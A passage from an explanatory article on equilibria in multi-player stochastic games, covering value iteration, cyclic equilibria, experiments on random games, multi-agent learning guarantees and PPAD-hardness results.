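| Player 1's action values in state 1 (keep, send) | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Player 1's action values in state 2 (keep, send) | 7, 3 | 7, 3 |
| Player 2's action values in state 1 (keep, send) | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Player 2's action values in state 2 (keep, send) | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
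| Player 1's value from state 2 | 16/3 | 5 |
| Player 2's probability of sending | 5/12 | 1/2 |

An algorithm can determine from the action values that player 2 is indifferent in state 2, but not how often player 2 must send to keep player 1 indifferent too. If it also stored the values of the states, it could find this frequency by solving 7 − 4q = 16/3 in one game and 7 − 4q = 5 in the other, though it would still have to find the right values first. Zinkevich and colleagues mention this approach but knew of no algorithm that used it.

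Value iteration may instead be useful for finding cyclic equilibria. A cyclic equilibrium is a finite list of stationary profiles that the players use in rotation, such that no player can gain by deviating at any stage. If value iteration's choices repeat, reversing their order gives a candidate list. The players need a shared clock to follow the rotation, but they don't respond to past play.

Starting from zero, value iteration on the keep-or-send game repeats its choices every five rounds. Reversed, they form the following cyclic equilibrium.

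| Stage of the cycle | Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 | Payoffs from state 1 | Payoffs from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sends | sends | (6.82, 6.21) | (4.57, 4.71) |
| 2 | sends | keeps | (6.10, 6.28) | (9.10, 4.28) |
| 3 | keeps | keeps | (5.19, 2.62) | (8.13, 4.37) |
| 4 | keeps | keeps | (5.59, 3.49) | (6.84, 4.49) |
| 5 | keeps | sends | (6.12, 4.66) | (5.12, 4.66) |

If play starts in state 1 at stage 1 of the cycle, player 1 sends, player 2 keeps for three stages and then sends play back, and the cycle repeats. Player 2 doesn't send earlier because player 1 would then keep play in state 1 until the next cycle. Both players get more than in the stationary equilibrium, which gives them 4 and 16/3. But if play starts in state 1 at stage 3, player 2 gets only 2.62.

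Zinkevich and colleagues also tested value iteration on random games with γ = 0.75. Stage payoffs were whole numbers from 0 to 99, and each action profile led to one randomly chosen state. They ran 1,000 rounds on each game and looked for a fixed profile or a cycle of up to 100 profiles.

The first experiment ran value iteration on 1,000 generated turn-based games for each combination of two to five states and two to ten actions, 36,000 in all. In the worst combinations, value iteration failed to reach a stationary equilibrium in roughly a tenth of the games. Nearly half of all failures were games with no deterministic stationary equilibrium. The others had one that value iteration didn't find. Value iteration settled into a cycle in 99.99 per cent of games.

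In the second experiment, two players moved simultaneously in 100 random games of each size. The one-stage games could have several equilibria, so the researchers tried eight rules for choosing among them. In 26 per cent of games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the eight rules led to a stationary equilibrium. A rule that picks the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff reached a cycle about 99 per cent of the time. These cycles are correlated equilibria, so the players need a device that gives them recommendations as well as a clock.

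The success with turn-based games fits the later complexity results, since equilibria that depend on the stage are easy to compute in those games. But random games may be easier than the ones people care about, and a PPAD-hardness proof concerns the worst case. So the experiments don't show that either kind of equilibrium is easy to find in large, structured games.

### What players can learn

The algorithms so far have had access to the game's payoffs and transition probabilities. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, players usually have to learn from experience, and each changes its strategy while the others are learning. Garrido-Merchán (2026) stresses in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an independent learner faces a Markov decision process only if the other players' strategies stay fixed. Guarantees for single-player learning therefore don't carry over.

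In the keep-or-send game, players may never reach the equilibrium if each repeatedly adjusts its probability of sending in the direction that raises its own payoff. When player 2 sends more often than in equilibrium, player 1 lowers its probability of sending. When player 1 sends less often than in equilibrium, player 2 lowers its probability too. Near the equilibrium, the two probabilities circle around it, and with steps of a fixed size they spiral slowly outwards.

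Researchers have proved that learning leads to an approximate stationary Nash equilibrium in several classes of games:

- In two-player zero-sum games, there are efficient algorithms for players who don't know the payoffs or the transition probabilities.
- In Markov potential games, separate adjustments by the players together climb the potential.
- In some games with a single controller, where one player alone determines the transitions, a modified gradient method works.

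The third result is from *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2023). Its method, optimistic gradient descent, adds to each step the difference between the latest gradient and the previous one, to anticipate how the other players will change their strategies. The number of steps is proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it. Each player must receive the exact gradient of its own payoff.

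The theorem requires "equilibrium collapse" as well as a single controller. This means that, for any coarse correlated equilibrium, if each player independently plays its own part, the result is a Nash equilibrium. This holds in two-player zero-sum games and in some zero-sum games with more players, where payoffs come from separate interactions between pairs.

Neither condition is enough on its own. A game with one state trivially has a single controller, but its equilibria can be PPAD-hard to find. In turn-based games, stationary coarse correlated equilibria are Nash equilibria, but finding them is PPAD-hard too. The keep-or-send game falls outside the theorem because both players influence the transitions. The optimistic correction still makes play in that game spiral toward the equilibrium instead of away from it, if the players start close to it and take small steps.

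The guarantees for zero-sum games don't extend to teams. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves that computing equilibria is PPAD-hard in games between two teams with directly opposed interests, even when each team's payoff is a sum of payoffs from pairs of players.

With general payoffs, the strongest guarantees are for goals weaker than Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm with which players who don't know the game can learn an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium that depends on the stage. The players learn separately but need shared random numbers. The experience they need grows in proportion to the number of players, rather than exponentially as in earlier methods with the same goal.

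Proofs from 2026 for Nash equilibria add other restrictions. Etesami's bound is useful only if the game is close to a potential game, and Mavroforas and Roosta have to assume that their algorithm doesn't jump between equilibria.

Garrido-Merchán also reviews impossibility results for "uncoupled" learning, in which players adjust their strategies without using the others' payoffs. No learning rule in the classes covered leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. This obstacle is separate from PPAD-hardness because it concerns what players know rather than how fast they can compute.

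Trained systems play multiplayer poker and the board game Diplomacy at a high level, although neither game belongs to a class these theorems cover. Beating people doesn't show that a system's strategies are close to an equilibrium, however. Testing for an ε-equilibrium means measuring how much each player could gain by switching to its best reply while the other strategies stay fixed. For stationary strategies in a small game, this is quick to calculate because the player who switches faces an ordinary Markov decision process. In large games, researchers can usually only train a new opponent to exploit the system. If that opponent finds a large gain, the strategies aren't close to an equilibrium, but if it finds none, a better-trained opponent might still succeed.
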